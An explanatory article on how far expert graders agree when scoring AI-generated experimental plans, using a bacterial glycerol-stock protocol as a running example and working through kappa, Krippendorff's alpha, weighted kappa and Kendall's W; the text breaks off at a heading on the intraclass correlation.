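# Agreement between expert graders scoring AI-generated experimental plans

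## What expert graders score and what their agreement measures

An experimental plan is a written procedure for an experiment. It can be a short research design or a full laboratory protocol that gives every volume, temperature and waiting time. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write both kinds. Researchers evaluate these plans by asking working scientists to score them, usually for correctness, completeness and feasibility. Two scientists often give the same plan different scores, and agreement is how closely their scores match.

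Experts assess AI-generated experimental plans either as graders, who score them for a study, or as reviewers, who decide whether a laboratory may carry them out. A reviewer's decision can be the last safety check before people or robots start work.

### A plan for freezing bacteria

Laboratories keep useful strains of the bacterium *E. coli* as frozen stocks. Someone grows the bacteria overnight in broth, mixes the culture with glycerol, which protects the cells from freezing damage, and puts the tube in a very cold freezer. O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023), in *BioPlanner*, had OpenAI's model GPT-4 write a plan for this. They gave the model eight permitted operations, taken from existing protocols, and it answered in simplified computer code. In words, the plan goes like this:

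1. Put 5 mL of LB, a standard broth, in a screw-top tube and add the antibiotic ampicillin at 100 µg/mL.
2. Add a single colony of *E. coli*.
3. Incubate overnight at 37 °C with shaking.
4. Put 0.5 mL of glycerol in a second screw-top tube.
5. Add 0.5 mL of the overnight culture.
6. Turn the tube over to mix.
7. Store it at −80 °C.

Newer systems go into more detail. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtoPilot, a system of several cooperating AI agents that takes an experiment through five layers: the scientific intent, the protocol, an operating procedure for a person, an operating procedure for a device, and the instrument code. Each layer specifies details that the one above left open. The layer a grader sees therefore matters, because a missing tube size could stop a robot but is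 hardly a defect in a research design.

*Correctness* is whether the steps in the plan are right. Incubating at 4 °C instead of the correct 37 °C would be an error, because the bacteria would hardly grow. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give this swap as an example of the errors they put into 2,000 sound biology protocols to test whether software could repair them. They also made distant steps contradict each other, for instance by preparing one number of samples and later using reagents for another. GPT-4's plan has a small contradiction in step 4, where the ingredient is written as "glycerol" in the instruction but as 50% glycerol in the comment beside it. Pure glycerol would give a final concentration of 50%, and the 50% solution would give 25%.

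The ampicillin is harder to judge. The request did not mention an antibiotic, and ampicillin kills *E. coli* unless the strain carries a resistance gene, as many laboratory strains do. Whether step 1 is right therefore depends on whether the strain is resistant, which the plan does not state.

*Completeness* is whether the plan contains everything someone needs to carry it out. Li and colleagues also made plans less complete, by deleting steps that later steps relied on and by replacing exact amounts with phrases like "an appropriate amount of buffer". GPT-4's plan for the frozen stock can be compared with a human-written protocol, Addgene's *Creating Bacterial Glycerol Stocks for Long-term Storage of Plasmids*. (Addgene distributes plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can carry.) Both use the same volumes, but GPT-4's plan leaves out Addgene's instructions for diluting the glycerol,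 labeling both the lid and the tube before freezing (frozen tubes are hard to write on), and recovering the bacteria without thawing the stock.

Is it incomplete, then? Luo, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *From Intention to Implementation*, a study of plans for computational biomedical research, define completeness as a fraction:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{steps in the plan}}{\text{steps in the plan} + \text{steps that should be added}}$$

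A grader who would add only a labelling step to GPT-4's seven steps gives a score of 7/8, or about 0.88, while one who would also add the dilution and recovery steps gives 7/10. Both graders count correctly but have different readers in mind, and the formula doesn't account for that difference.

Luo and colleagues define correctness as the share of steps without factual errors. Plans with short steps scored better on this measure because a step with less detail has less room for error, so their formula cuts the score of plans with very short steps by up to half. The criteria are therefore not independent, since a writer can gain correctness by leaving things out.

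*Feasibility* is whether the plan could be carried out with the people, equipment and materials it assumes. The frozen stock needs a shaking incubator and a −80 °C freezer, which most biology laboratories have. GPT-4 wrote a second plan for O'Donoghue and colleagues, for growing *Symbiodinium*, a microscopic organism that lives in corals, and extracting its DNA. A scientist judged both plans accurate and detailed enough for a competent colleague to follow, but the team ran only the bacterial one because they had no *Symbiodinium*. Software can do part of this check. ProtoPilot can prompt its user to confirm that the materials are available and that the instruments can do the work. LabCompiler compares each group of actions with what 45 devices can do and assigns to a person any work that no device can do.

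### Why there is no answer key

O'Donoghue and colleagues give two reasons why comparing a plan's text with that of a correct plan is a poor way to grade it. Protocols are sensitive to tiny details, so two plans can share nearly all their words and have different outcomes. A procedure can also be described correctly at several levels of detail, so a technique that takes one line in one protocol may take several paragraphs in another.

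There is also often more than one right way to do a step. *Glycerol Stocking*, a protocol from the Galloway Lab at MIT, calls for adding 2 mL of 60% glycerol to 4 mL of culture, for a final concentration of 20%. Addgene's recipe gives 25%. Addgene notes that nobody knows the best concentration and that most laboratories use 15–25%. A grader who used either recipe as the answer key would wrongly mark down a plan that used the other.

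Researchers rarely test plans by running the experiments. Jiang and colleagues scored plans for 294 tasks and took four workflows into the laboratory. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to using an answer key drawn from practice. Its 149 tasks are based on changes that scientists made to published protocols during real work, and it scores models on whether they handle the same change and its consequences. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the available credit. The models did comparatively badly on tasks that required a feel for what an expert would consider the "best" approach, and experts are presumably most likely to disagree on those tasks. The answer key records what one scientist chose to do, which shows that the choice was reasonable but not whether other choices were too. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a higher-scoring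 answer leads to a better experiment.

Running a plan in the lab gives only limited evidence that it is correct. O'Donoghue and colleagues thawed their frozen bacteria after one hour, spread them on a plate, and saw growth ten hours later, while a plate without bacteria stayed bare. They concluded that the plan was correct, but glycerol stocks are meant to keep bacteria alive for years, and one hour in the freezer is a weak test of that. The culture also grew in ampicillin, so their strain was presumably resistant. The same plan would have failed at step 3 with a strain that wasn't.

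Failures are just as hard to interpret. In one ProtoPilot experiment, colonies appeared on a control plate that should have stayed empty. The system attributed this to weakened ampicillin and too much liquid on the plates. The written plan should specify the volume, but the ampicillin could equally have weakened through careless storage, which no grader could have detected from the plan.

Studies mostly use a rubric in place of an answer key, listing the things a good answer should contain. In *LifeSciBench*, OpenAI's set of 750 life-science tasks, Liu, Ho and colleagues point out that an answer can reach the right broad conclusion and still be scientifically incomplete, so their rubrics give credit point by point. They based their reviews of the tasks on either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts. This policy seems sensible and may be the best available, but it means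 that where nobody can verify the answer, the reviews use expert agreement in place of truth.

### Comparing systems and approving one plan

How much disagreement matters depends on what the scores are for. To compare seven AI systems, Jiang and colleagues had three laboratory scientists rank the systems' plans for 34 requests. The scientists didn't know which system had written which plan, and their rankings agreed only moderately. ProtoPilot still came first about 71% of the time, compared with about 8% for BioProAgent. That gap was too large for disagreements over individual plans to reverse.

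Averaging is what makes this work. Suppose that each score on a five-point scale contains a random error of typically one point. If the errors are independent, the typical error of an average over $n$ plans is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so over 100 plans it is a tenth of a point. Ellis (2013), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives the more general relation. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored. If it is $\rho$, a true gap $\delta$ between two groups, measured in standard deviations, shows up in the scores as

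$$\delta_{\text{observed}} = \delta_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho}$$

With a reliability of 0.5, a true gap of one standard deviation appears as a gap of 0.71 standard deviations. A researcher can make up for the loss by using roughly twice as many plans, but this only helps against random error. If every grader favors long plans, a system that writes long plans will keep its advantage no matter how many plans are graded.

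Suppose a reviewer overlooks a problem with the ampicillin in one plan and is too strict with another. These errors would tend to cancel in a comparison of systems, which averages scores over many plans. But if she is deciding whether a laboratory should carry out each plan, the first error lets a flawed plan go ahead and the second stops a plan for no good reason.

Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Rejoinder*, make the same distinction for psychological tests, between research on people in general and decisions about individuals. They point out that reliability describes a group, and that a test with a reliability of 0.9 may still measure some individuals poorly. A recommendation cited in *We need to talk about reliability* sets the minimum at 0.7 for basic research and 0.9 for important practical decisions, where 0.95 is considered adequate. Even at 0.9, the typical error of a single score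 is $\sqrt{1-0.9}$, or about 0.32, times the standard deviation of all the scores. These thresholds come from tests of people, so they are at most a rough guide for experimental plans.

The reviewer's mistakes also do more harm when a robot carries out the plan, because there is no researcher at the bench to act as an informal second check. Researchers usually fill the gaps in a protocol as they work, which is why, as Li and colleagues note, different operators may carry out the same protocol differently. Someone working from GPT-4's plan would probably label the tube without being told to, and might ask about the ampicillin, but a robot would do neither. Li and colleagues warn that directly translating a defective protocol can produce valid code that runs an invalid experiment.

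A *fault* is a defect that should prevent a plan from being approved. A plan is faulty if it has at least one fault and sound if it has none. What counts as a fault depends on the purpose of the approval. For example, a reviewer responsible for the budget cares about a wasted week, but a safety reviewer may not.

### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement measures how closely graders' verdicts match each other, not how closely they match the truth about the plan. Radiology has the same problem with scores for the quality of medical images. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, observe that validity is hard to assess there because a reference standard is often missing, so studies report how consistent the raters are. They add that an agreement figure has no direct connection with clinical usefulness; the same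 figure can be good enough in one setting and too low in another.

The bacterial plan shows how graders' agreement can differ from their accuracy. Suppose two graders must approve or reject each of four altered versions of it.

| Change to the plan | Verdicts | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Incubate at 4 °C | Both reject | The bacteria hardly grow, so both are right |
| Use a named strain that has no resistance to ampicillin | Both approve | The antibiotic kills the culture, so both are wrong |
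| Freeze twelve tubes, each with 0.5 mL of culture | One approves, one rejects | Twelve tubes need 6 mL and the plan makes 5 mL, so the one who rejects is right |
| Give the plan, with no labelling step, to a reader whose experience nobody has specified | One approves, one rejects | A trained scientist would label the tubes anyway and a beginner might not, so both verdicts are defensible |

The agreement score is the same for the 4 °C version and the ampicillin version. In the ampicillin case, both graders may work with resistant strains every day and add the antibiotic out of habit, and a third grader from the same laboratory would probably have approved the plan too. Experts with the same training can miss the same errors, in which case more agreement among them is no reassurance that the plan is sound.

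Disagreement is a little more informative. The two verdicts on the twelve tubes cannot both be right, so at least one grader has made a mistake, even if nobody knows which. With the missing labels, neither grader can be called mistaken until someone specifies who will carry out the plan. Luo and colleagues avoided such cases when they had experts score plans directly. They left out completeness and the order of the steps, on the grounds that researchers may design "divergent yet valid" experiments. That is reasonable in a study, but a reviewer still has to approve or reject a plan that is missing a vital step.

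O'Donoghue and colleagues report one scientist's judgment of GPT-4's two plans. A second scientist might have sent the bacterial plan back with a question about the ampicillin, in which case whether the plan went ahead would have depended on who read it. How much one reviewer's approval shows about a plan depends on how often a second expert would make the same decision.

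## Collecting scores that can reveal disagreement

To find out how often a second expert would make the same decision, researchers need at least two experts to score the same plans. The experts should work independently, without knowing who or what wrote each plan, and should all score the same unit, whether that is a step, a whole plan or an AI system. The plans should vary in quality, and the researchers should publish the scores from before any discussion.

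### Two experts on the same plans

The plan for freezing *E. coli* was a small part of O'Donoghue and colleagues' work, which mostly concerned 100 human-written protocols from the website Protocols.io. GPT-4 translated these into pseudocode, the same kind of simplified computer code as in the bacterial plan. One "competent laboratory scientist" then checked the originals and translations line by line. The scientist judged whether each original made sense, whether its title and description gave a colleague enough information to attempt the experiment, and whether the pseudocode was accurate. The scientist also corrected any errors in the pseudocode.

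Of the 100 translations, 59 needed no edits, 24 needed edits to one to three lines, and 17 needed more. The most common error was a number without a unit, which in most cases wouldn't stop a competent scientist. It was more serious when the pseudocode left out details of technique or the composition of materials such as buffers. The 41 edited translations had 11.8 changed lines on average, or about 484 in total. The 24 lightly edited ones account for at most 72 of these, so the other 17 averaged at least 24 changed lines.

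The figure of 59 measures how faithfully GPT-4 translated plans that people had written, not how often its own plans are right. It also can't show how far scientists agree, because the published counts fit very different levels of agreement. Suppose a second scientist had also passed exactly 59 of the 100 translations. If they were the same 59, the two scientists would agree on all 100. If the overlap were as small as possible, they would both pass only 18 and disagree about the other 82. If each had picked 59 at random, they would agree on about 52.

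The corrected pseudocode then became the answer key for scoring language models automatically. If the scientist left an error in, a model that avoided it would have lost credit.

The two plans that GPT-4 itself wrote also had only one judge. No second grader appears in the paper's full text or in the abstract that O'Donoghue and colleagues published in the proceedings of EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. An undergraduate described in the appendix attempted some of the models' exercises, such as choosing the next step of a protocol, but did no grading.

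The successful run of the bacterial plan adds evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it was one trial of one approved plan. Even if only half of approved plans worked, a single trial would succeed half the time. There was no rejected plan to run for comparison, so the trial can't show whether plans the scientist approved were more likely to work. It also provides no evidence about agreement between graders. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to AI agents, accurately cites the study for automating the evaluation of protocol planning. Anyone who cites the study on expert evaluation should add that each verdict came from one scientist.

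Adding experts can reveal disagreement only if some of them score the same items. In *BioProBench*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) had five PhD-level biologists check more than 55,000 questions and exercises based on protocols, as well as every item in the test set. They don't report how many biologists checked each item or how well the biologists agreed. Even with one biologist per item, each would have had to check more than 11,000 items on average, which may be why second opinions are rare. It takes less work to have all the graders score a shared subset and divide the rest. In *AbGen* (2025), a test of how well models design ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of an AI system to see what it contributed), four experts separately scored the same 40 designs. Luo and colleagues had three experts independently score the same 18 plans, so they could report agreement.

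### Independent scores from graders who don't know the source

A grader who sees a colleague's score may adopt it, in which case the two matching scores reflect only one judgment. The same can happen when both graders see a score from another source. In *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), a study of an AI system that writes and adapts biological protocols, domain experts reviewed system-assisted assessments of 376 outputs and confirmed the final scores. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes in the assessments, but if two experts both accept a suggested score of 84 out of 100, they might not each have given 84 on their own.

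Seeing a reference answer can also make graders' scores more alike. The graders in *AbGen* scored each design before they saw the reference version, and could then adjust their scores for anything they had overlooked. If researchers keep both sets of scores, they can use the first set to measure how far the experts agree unaided, and the changes to measure how much the reference influenced them.

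Graders who know a plan's source may agree because they share an opinion of the source. Two people who distrust AI, for example, could both mark down the same plans for that reason and look consistent. The scientist who checked GPT-4's translations couldn't be blinded to the source, since the task was to compare a human original with its machine translation. Li and colleagues did blind their graders when they audited scores that language models had given to repaired protocols and other outputs. Two experts independently scored each sampled response without knowing which model had produced it or what score it already had.

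Graders can sometimes tell which system wrote a plan even when its name is hidden. A plan in pseudocode is easy to recognize among plans in prose, so it helps to put all the plans into one format before grading. Someone then has to check that the reformatting hasn't fixed a defect or added one.

### A step, a whole plan or an AI system

Experts tend to agree more when they judge a single step, because the question is narrow, such as whether 37 °C is right for an incubation. In *An Annotated Corpus for Machine Reading of Instructions in Wet Lab Protocols* (2018), four people labeled the same ten human-written protocols. Their agreement was 0.76 when marking materials and actions and 0.66 when marking how these were related within a step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

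In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) found a wider gap when one person and three language models classified 55 papers related to AI agent evaluation. Their agreement was 0.83 on which agreement statistic a paper used, if any, but only 0.54 on whether the statistic suited the study's design. Neither exercise involved grading plans, but checking a stated temperature is a bit like looking up a statistic, and judging whether a plan would work is more like judging whether a statistic suits a design.

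Step-level agreement also looks high because most steps are correct. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) assembled a test set of 2,649 protocols, 1,304 of which contain at least one error. Only 1,342 of the 11,701 steps are wrong. A grader who marked everything correct would match the labels on 89% of the steps but only 51% of the protocols. The model GPT-6-luna matched slightly fewer step labels than that grader would (88%), but more protocol labels (65%).

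Small disagreements about steps add up over a plan. If two graders agree on each step with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, they agree on every step of an $n$-step plan with probability $p^n$. The protocols that GPT-4 translated had about 12 steps on average, and

$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$$

so two graders could truthfully report 95% agreement on steps and still differ somewhere in nearly half of the plans.

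A more serious problem is that some faults don't belong to any single step. In one example, Li and colleagues deleted the step that stops a labeling reaction before the cells are washed. Every remaining line is correct, so a grader who goes line by line has nothing to mark wrong. They also made distant steps contradict each other, requiring the altered statement to stay plausible on its own. AI models had trouble with these contradictions even though they could read the whole protocol. Claude Opus 5 identified the type of error in 79% of the protocols with a wrong parameter or reagent, but in only 54% of those with a contradiction between steps.

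Shao and colleagues partly address this by labeling each step in the context of the full protocol, with a separate category for steps whose prerequisites are missing. That works if graders read the whole plan before scoring its steps.

Averaging scores over an AI system's plans hides disagreement about individual plans. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two researchers with chemistry expertise rated 60 records of how AI agents had reasoned about experiments. Their ratings of the quality of the agents' predictions had a correlation of 0.94 when averaged for each AI system, but 0.65 for single records. The higher figure is suitable for comparing systems. For decisions about approving plans, it is best to have each expert approve or reject the whole plan. Comments on individual steps are still worth collecting because they show where experts with different verdicts disagree.

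### Plans of varied quality

If every plan in a set is excellent, two graders will approve them all, and their perfect agreement will be no evidence that they would notice the same faults. Benchmark designers often produce sets like this on purpose. For LifeSciBench, Liu and colleagues allowed any number of revisions before they accepted a task. When 453 other experts then assessed the tasks, 98% agreed that the tasks reflected realistic work. Sivakumar and colleagues had at least two independent experts rate each task, and kept only tasks rated "Very Strong" or "Excellent" on four criteria, including scientific soundness. This is good quality control for tasks and scoring rubrics, but it leaves a narrow range of ratings and little for experts to disagree about.

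Mixing excellent plans with nonsense is no better, since almost anyone can tell them apart. The set should resemble the plans reviewers will face, including borderline cases. Planting errors in sound plans guarantees some faults and provides known answers to check the verdicts against, but planted errors may be more clear-cut than natural ones. Li and colleagues therefore also collected 259 real errors from protocols by teams in iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition. However, the experts kept only protocols in which they could reliably identify a main defect and a correction, so the set probably leaves out the cases experts would argue about.

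### Scores from before any discussion

When two graders discuss their differences and settle on a joint score, that score doesn't show how far apart their original scores were. For part of their data, Shao and colleagues had two people with biological expertise independently review each protocol without seeing the proposed labels. The two "agreed on their review judgments", and the researchers removed 591 records with unresolved review findings. A reader can't tell how often the two reviewers differed at first, or whether the removed records were the ones they differed about.

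Averaging scores also hides disagreement. Li and colleagues had two experts from a group of eight audit each response in a 30% sample of the models' responses, so they could have measured how well the experts agreed. Instead, they report that the experts' average scores were within 1.8 percentage points of the language models' averages. If one expert gave two repaired protocols scores of 2 and 0, and the other gave them 0 and 2, both would average 1 despite disagreeing as much as the study's 0–2 scale allows.

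*ProCARE* (2026) offers a better model. Five blinded experts assessed 36 cases in which an AI system had carried out a study of clinical data, and the paper sets out a long format for the raw ratings, with one row per rating, before any averaging. Publishing a table like that would let anyone calculate agreement however they prefer and see whether one grader is out of line with the rest.

### How many plans and graders

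Agreement figures from small samples are imprecise. In *TerraBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on earth-science data, two people decided whether to accept or reject each of 50 items. They disagreed about six, so their agreement was 88%. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{50}} \approx 0.046$$

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 97%. Their kappa, which is agreement after subtracting what chance would produce, was 0.694, and the same calculation gives it an interval of about 0.46 to 0.92. Researchers would describe the two ends of that range very differently. Halving the width takes four times as many items. And two graders who never disagree over 20 plans could still, at the same level of confidence, disagree about as many as 14% of all such plans.

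Counting steps instead of plans doesn't solve this, because disagreements cluster. A grader who doesn't know a technique may misjudge several steps of the same plan. If there are $n$ plans with $m$ steps each, and disagreements within a plan have a correlation of $r$, the steps are worth only

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With 20 plans of 12 steps and a correlation of 0.3, the 240 steps are worth about 56. Sivakumar and colleagues had a similar problem with their models' scores, since their 149 tasks came from 96 protocols. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole protocols.

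Scoring more plans can't make up for having too few graders. If the same two people scored a thousand plans, their scores would give a very precise measure of their agreement, but another pair from other laboratories might agree much less. Three graders form three pairs and five form ten, so a larger panel shows how much agreement depends on who does the grading.

Even three graders is a small number. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. At least two of them gave the same answer to 310 of 336 questions (92%), but Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.34. With so few raters, one different answer had a large effect on alpha. But the 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because at least two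 of three people always agree on a yes-or-no question.

### What a report should state

Of the 55 papers in the survey by Caban, 26 report no agreement figure that corrects for chance. The sample wasn't random, so the share in the whole field may be different. A reader who has to judge a claim that experts approved a plan needs to know:

- how many graders there were, what they specialize in, and how many scored each plan
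- what they could see while scoring, including the source of the plan, other people's scores, suggested scores and reference answers
- whether they scored steps, plans or systems, and which of these the agreement figure refers to
- what reader, equipment and materials they were told to assume
- where the plans came from, how good they were, and which ones the researchers left out and why
- every grader's first score for every plan, and any later changes
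- agreement on each criterion separately, with an interval that treats steps from the same plan as related

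## Choosing and calculating a measure of agreement

Once researchers have every grader's first score for every plan, they usually summarize the graders' agreement in a single number. At least seven measures are common, and on the same scores one can be below 0 while another is 1. The suitable measure depends on how many graders there are, whether they give verdicts, scores or rankings, and what decision the number will be used for.

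### Two reviewers and 100 plans

Suppose two reviewers independently pass or fail the same 100 plans.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| A fails | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of plans with matching verdicts:

$$p_o = \frac{85+3}{100} = 0.88$$

This percentage is easy to understand, but two reviewers can reach it without reading closely. If A and B had each failed nine of the 100 plans at random, they would both have passed about 83 and both failed about one, so they would have agreed on about 84% of the plans by chance.

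*Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this chance agreement, $p_e$, and divides by the most that the reviewers could have gained over chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Chance agreement comes from the reviewers' own pass and fail rates, so here

$$p_e = 0.91 \times 0.91 + 0.09 \times 0.09 = 0.836 \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.836}{1 - 0.836} \approx 0.27$$

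Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. A kappa of 0.27 means that A and B disagree nearly three quarters as often (1 − 0.27 = 0.73) as they would if they picked their failures at random, which is hard to tell from their 88% agreement alone.

The reason is in the bottom right of the table. A failed nine plans, and B failed only three of those nine. When one reviewer fails a plan, the other does so a third of the time. If the reviewers fail different numbers of plans, the general formula for agreement on failures is

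$$\frac{2a}{2a+b+c} = \frac{2 \times 3}{2 \times 3 + 6 + 6} = 0.33$$

where $a$ is the number both fail, and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers each fails alone. The same formula for passes gives 0.93. Percent agreement is an average of these two figures, weighted by how often the reviewers fail and pass plans:

$$0.09 \times 0.33 + 0.91 \times 0.93 \approx 0.88$$

When graders pass most plans, percent agreement depends little on whether they fail the same ones. If graders A and B had never failed the same plan, with 88 plans passed by both and 6 failed by each alone, their agreement would still have been 88%.

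A safety check exists to stop faulty plans, so agreement on failures is the relevant measure. In this example, a plan that one reviewer would stop has a two-in-three chance of going ahead if the other reviewer gets it instead, regardless of which reviewer is right.

### How rare faults lower kappa

Now suppose that both reviewers pass 44 plans, both fail 44, and each alone fails 6. Agreement is again 88%. But each reviewer now fails half of the plans, so chance agreement is only 0.5, and

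$$\kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.76$$

When one reviewer fails a plan in this set, the other does so 88% of the time.

A real case from veterinary medicine has almost the same numbers. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) used data from two specialists who examined 60 dogs for an eye abnormality and decided which were fit for breeding. For the left eyes, the specialists agreed on 53 of 60, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18. They agreed on failing only one eye, and their agreement on failures was 22%. When Kowalska and her coauthors rebalanced the numbers so that about half of the eyes failed, without changing the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

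Kappa can fall even when the reviewers are no less accurate. If two reviewers each fail 80% of faulty plans and 5% of sound ones, and make their mistakes independently, their kappa depends heavily on how common faulty plans are.

| Share of plans that are faulty | Percent agreement | Kappa | Agreement on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 76% |
| 10% | 88% | 0.46 | 53% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.18 | 23% |

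When only 2% of plans are faulty, about three quarters of the plans that a reviewer fails are sound, and two reviewers rarely fail the same sound plan. Percent agreement goes up while the other two figures go down.

So neither kappa nor agreement on failures carries over from one set of plans to another with a different share of faults. If a team plants errors in half of its test plans, it will probably find much better agreement than the same reviewers would show on a laboratory's ordinary submissions. (Working backwards from kappa to the share of faults that a reviewer misses takes further assumptions, which come later.)

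Some statisticians see low kappa despite high agreement as a defect in kappa, and have proposed replacements. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared several of them. In their most extreme example, two raters both say yes to 90 of 100 items and disagree on the other ten. Agreement is 90% and kappa is −0.05. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which, like Gwet's AC1, stays close to percent agreement in lopsided tables like this one.

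That closeness hides the disagreement about failures. For the 100 plans above, AC1 is 0.86 and the B-statistic is 0.87, compared with 0.76 and 0.77 for the balanced set. Both coefficients are therefore higher for the reviewers who agree on a third of their failures. A third replacement, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, equals $2p_o - 1$, so it is 0.76 for both sets and adds no information to percent agreement.

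A better remedy, which Shankar and Bangdiwala credit to Cicchetti and Feinstein, is to report agreement on each verdict separately. Reporting how many plans each reviewer failed also helps, because kappa can even be higher when reviewers differ in strictness. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, the raters agree on 60% of items. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater says yes to 60% of the items and the other to 70%, but 0.26 when they say yes to 60% and 30%. Raters with such different standards would agree less often by chance, so the same 60% agreement gives a higher kappa.

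### More than two graders

With three or more graders, researchers have to decide what counts as agreement. They could require everyone to agree, or a majority, but most coefficients use the average over all pairs of graders. If $R$ graders judge plan $i$ and $m_{ij}$ of them choose category $j$, the share of pairs that agree is

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j m_{ij}(m_{ij}-1)}{R(R-1)}$$

*Fleiss' kappa* uses the average of $P_i$ over all plans as $p_o$, where $P_i$ is the share of grader pairs that agree on plan $i$. If two graders pass a plan and one fails it, for example, one of the three pairs agrees, so $P_i = 1/3$. Chance agreement is $p_e = \sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is the share of all verdicts in category $j$. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

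Fleiss' kappa pools all the graders' verdicts, so different people can judge different plans, but pooling can hide one unusual grader. In a made-up example from Vanbelle and her coauthors, five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of babies' heart rates as normal or abnormal. Four of them call between 6 and 9 recordings abnormal, and the fifth calls 12 abnormal. Fleiss' kappa is 0.44 for all five and 0.74 without the fifth, so the agreement for every pair is worth reporting as well.

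When the same people grade every plan, Vanbelle and colleagues prefer Conger's kappa, which accounts for each grader's own pass rate. For the five obstetricians it is 0.45 instead of 0.44, so this choice matters far less than who is on the panel.

*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the disagreement within plans with the disagreement in the whole table:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two scores for the same plan, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two scores drawn from anywhere in the table. Researchers can calculate alpha even when some scores are missing, as happens when graders drop out or divide up the work. It also works with categories, ordered scores and measurements, because researchers can choose how to calculate the distance between two scores. With complete pass-or-fail data, alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa, and for the 100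 plans both are 0.27.

The choice of distance can change alpha substantially, so anyone interpreting the result needs to know which distance the researchers used. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, four readers assessed tissue from 50 breast cancer patients. For a five-level grouping of progesterone receptors, alpha was 0.56 when every mismatch counted equally and 0.83 when smaller mismatches counted less.

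Like kappa, alpha is sensitive to rare categories. It can also differ from a simple percentage because it compares pairs of ratings. This helps to explain why *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* reports 92% agreement but an alpha of 0.34. The 92% (310 questions) includes every question on which at least two of the three experts agreed, but when only two agreed, just one of the three pairs of ratings matched. All three experts agreed on most questions, so at least 64% of all pairs matched. Alpha's correction for chance accounts for the rest of the gap.

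The low alpha may make the experts look more divided than they were, since they directly contradicted each other on only four of the 336 questions. The researchers replaced alpha with the share of matching pairs for each question, which is easier to interpret but doesn't correct for chance. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the matching came from answers that experts give to almost every paper. Reporting both measures would have been better.

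### Ordered scores and rankings

Cohen's kappa treats a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale as no closer than a 1 and a 5. *Weighted kappa* corrects this by giving each combination of scores a penalty, $v_{jk}$:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j,k} v_{jk}\,p_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k} v_{jk}\,p_{j\cdot}\,p_{\cdot k}}$$

Here $p_{jk}$ is the share of plans that one grader scores $j$ and the other scores $k$, and the denominator is the penalty expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each score. The penalty is usually the distance between the scores (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights).

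In an example from *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024), two experts classify 33 heart-rate recordings as normal, suspicious or pathological. They agree on 23 and are one category apart on the other ten. Kappa, calculated from the paper's table, is 0.55 without weights, 0.66 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights. Researchers should therefore choose the weights before they see the scores, and state which they used.

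Quadratic-weighted kappa can also be high when two graders never give the same plan the same score. Suppose grader A scores 100 plans, 25 at each score from 1 to 4, and grader B scores every plan one point higher. Unweighted kappa is −0.23, but quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.71. A laboratory that approved every plan scoring at least 4 would approve 25 plans using A's scores and 50 using B's.

*Kendall's W* measures only whether graders put the plans in the same order. For $m$ graders who rank $n$ plans without ties,

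$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

$S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each plan's rank total and the average rank total. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. It suits studies where graders rank plans against each other, as Jiang and colleagues' three scientists did, but it can't be used to decide whether a plan is good enough. Graders A and B never give a plan the same score, yet their W is 1 after the usual correction for ties.

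*Reliability of a White Striping Scoring System* reports a similar result. Six observers scored photographs of turkey meat for white stripes. W was above 0.6, but kappa for exact agreement was poor to fair. Even in the best rounds, all six gave the same score to at most 32% of the photographs.

W is also easy to overrate when there are few graders, because random rankings give an average of $1/m$, not 0. With two graders, a W of 0.5 means no agreement at all. The average correlation between pairs of rankings is easier to interpret:

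$$\bar r = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

For six observers and a W of 0.6, it is 0.52.

### The intraclass correlation

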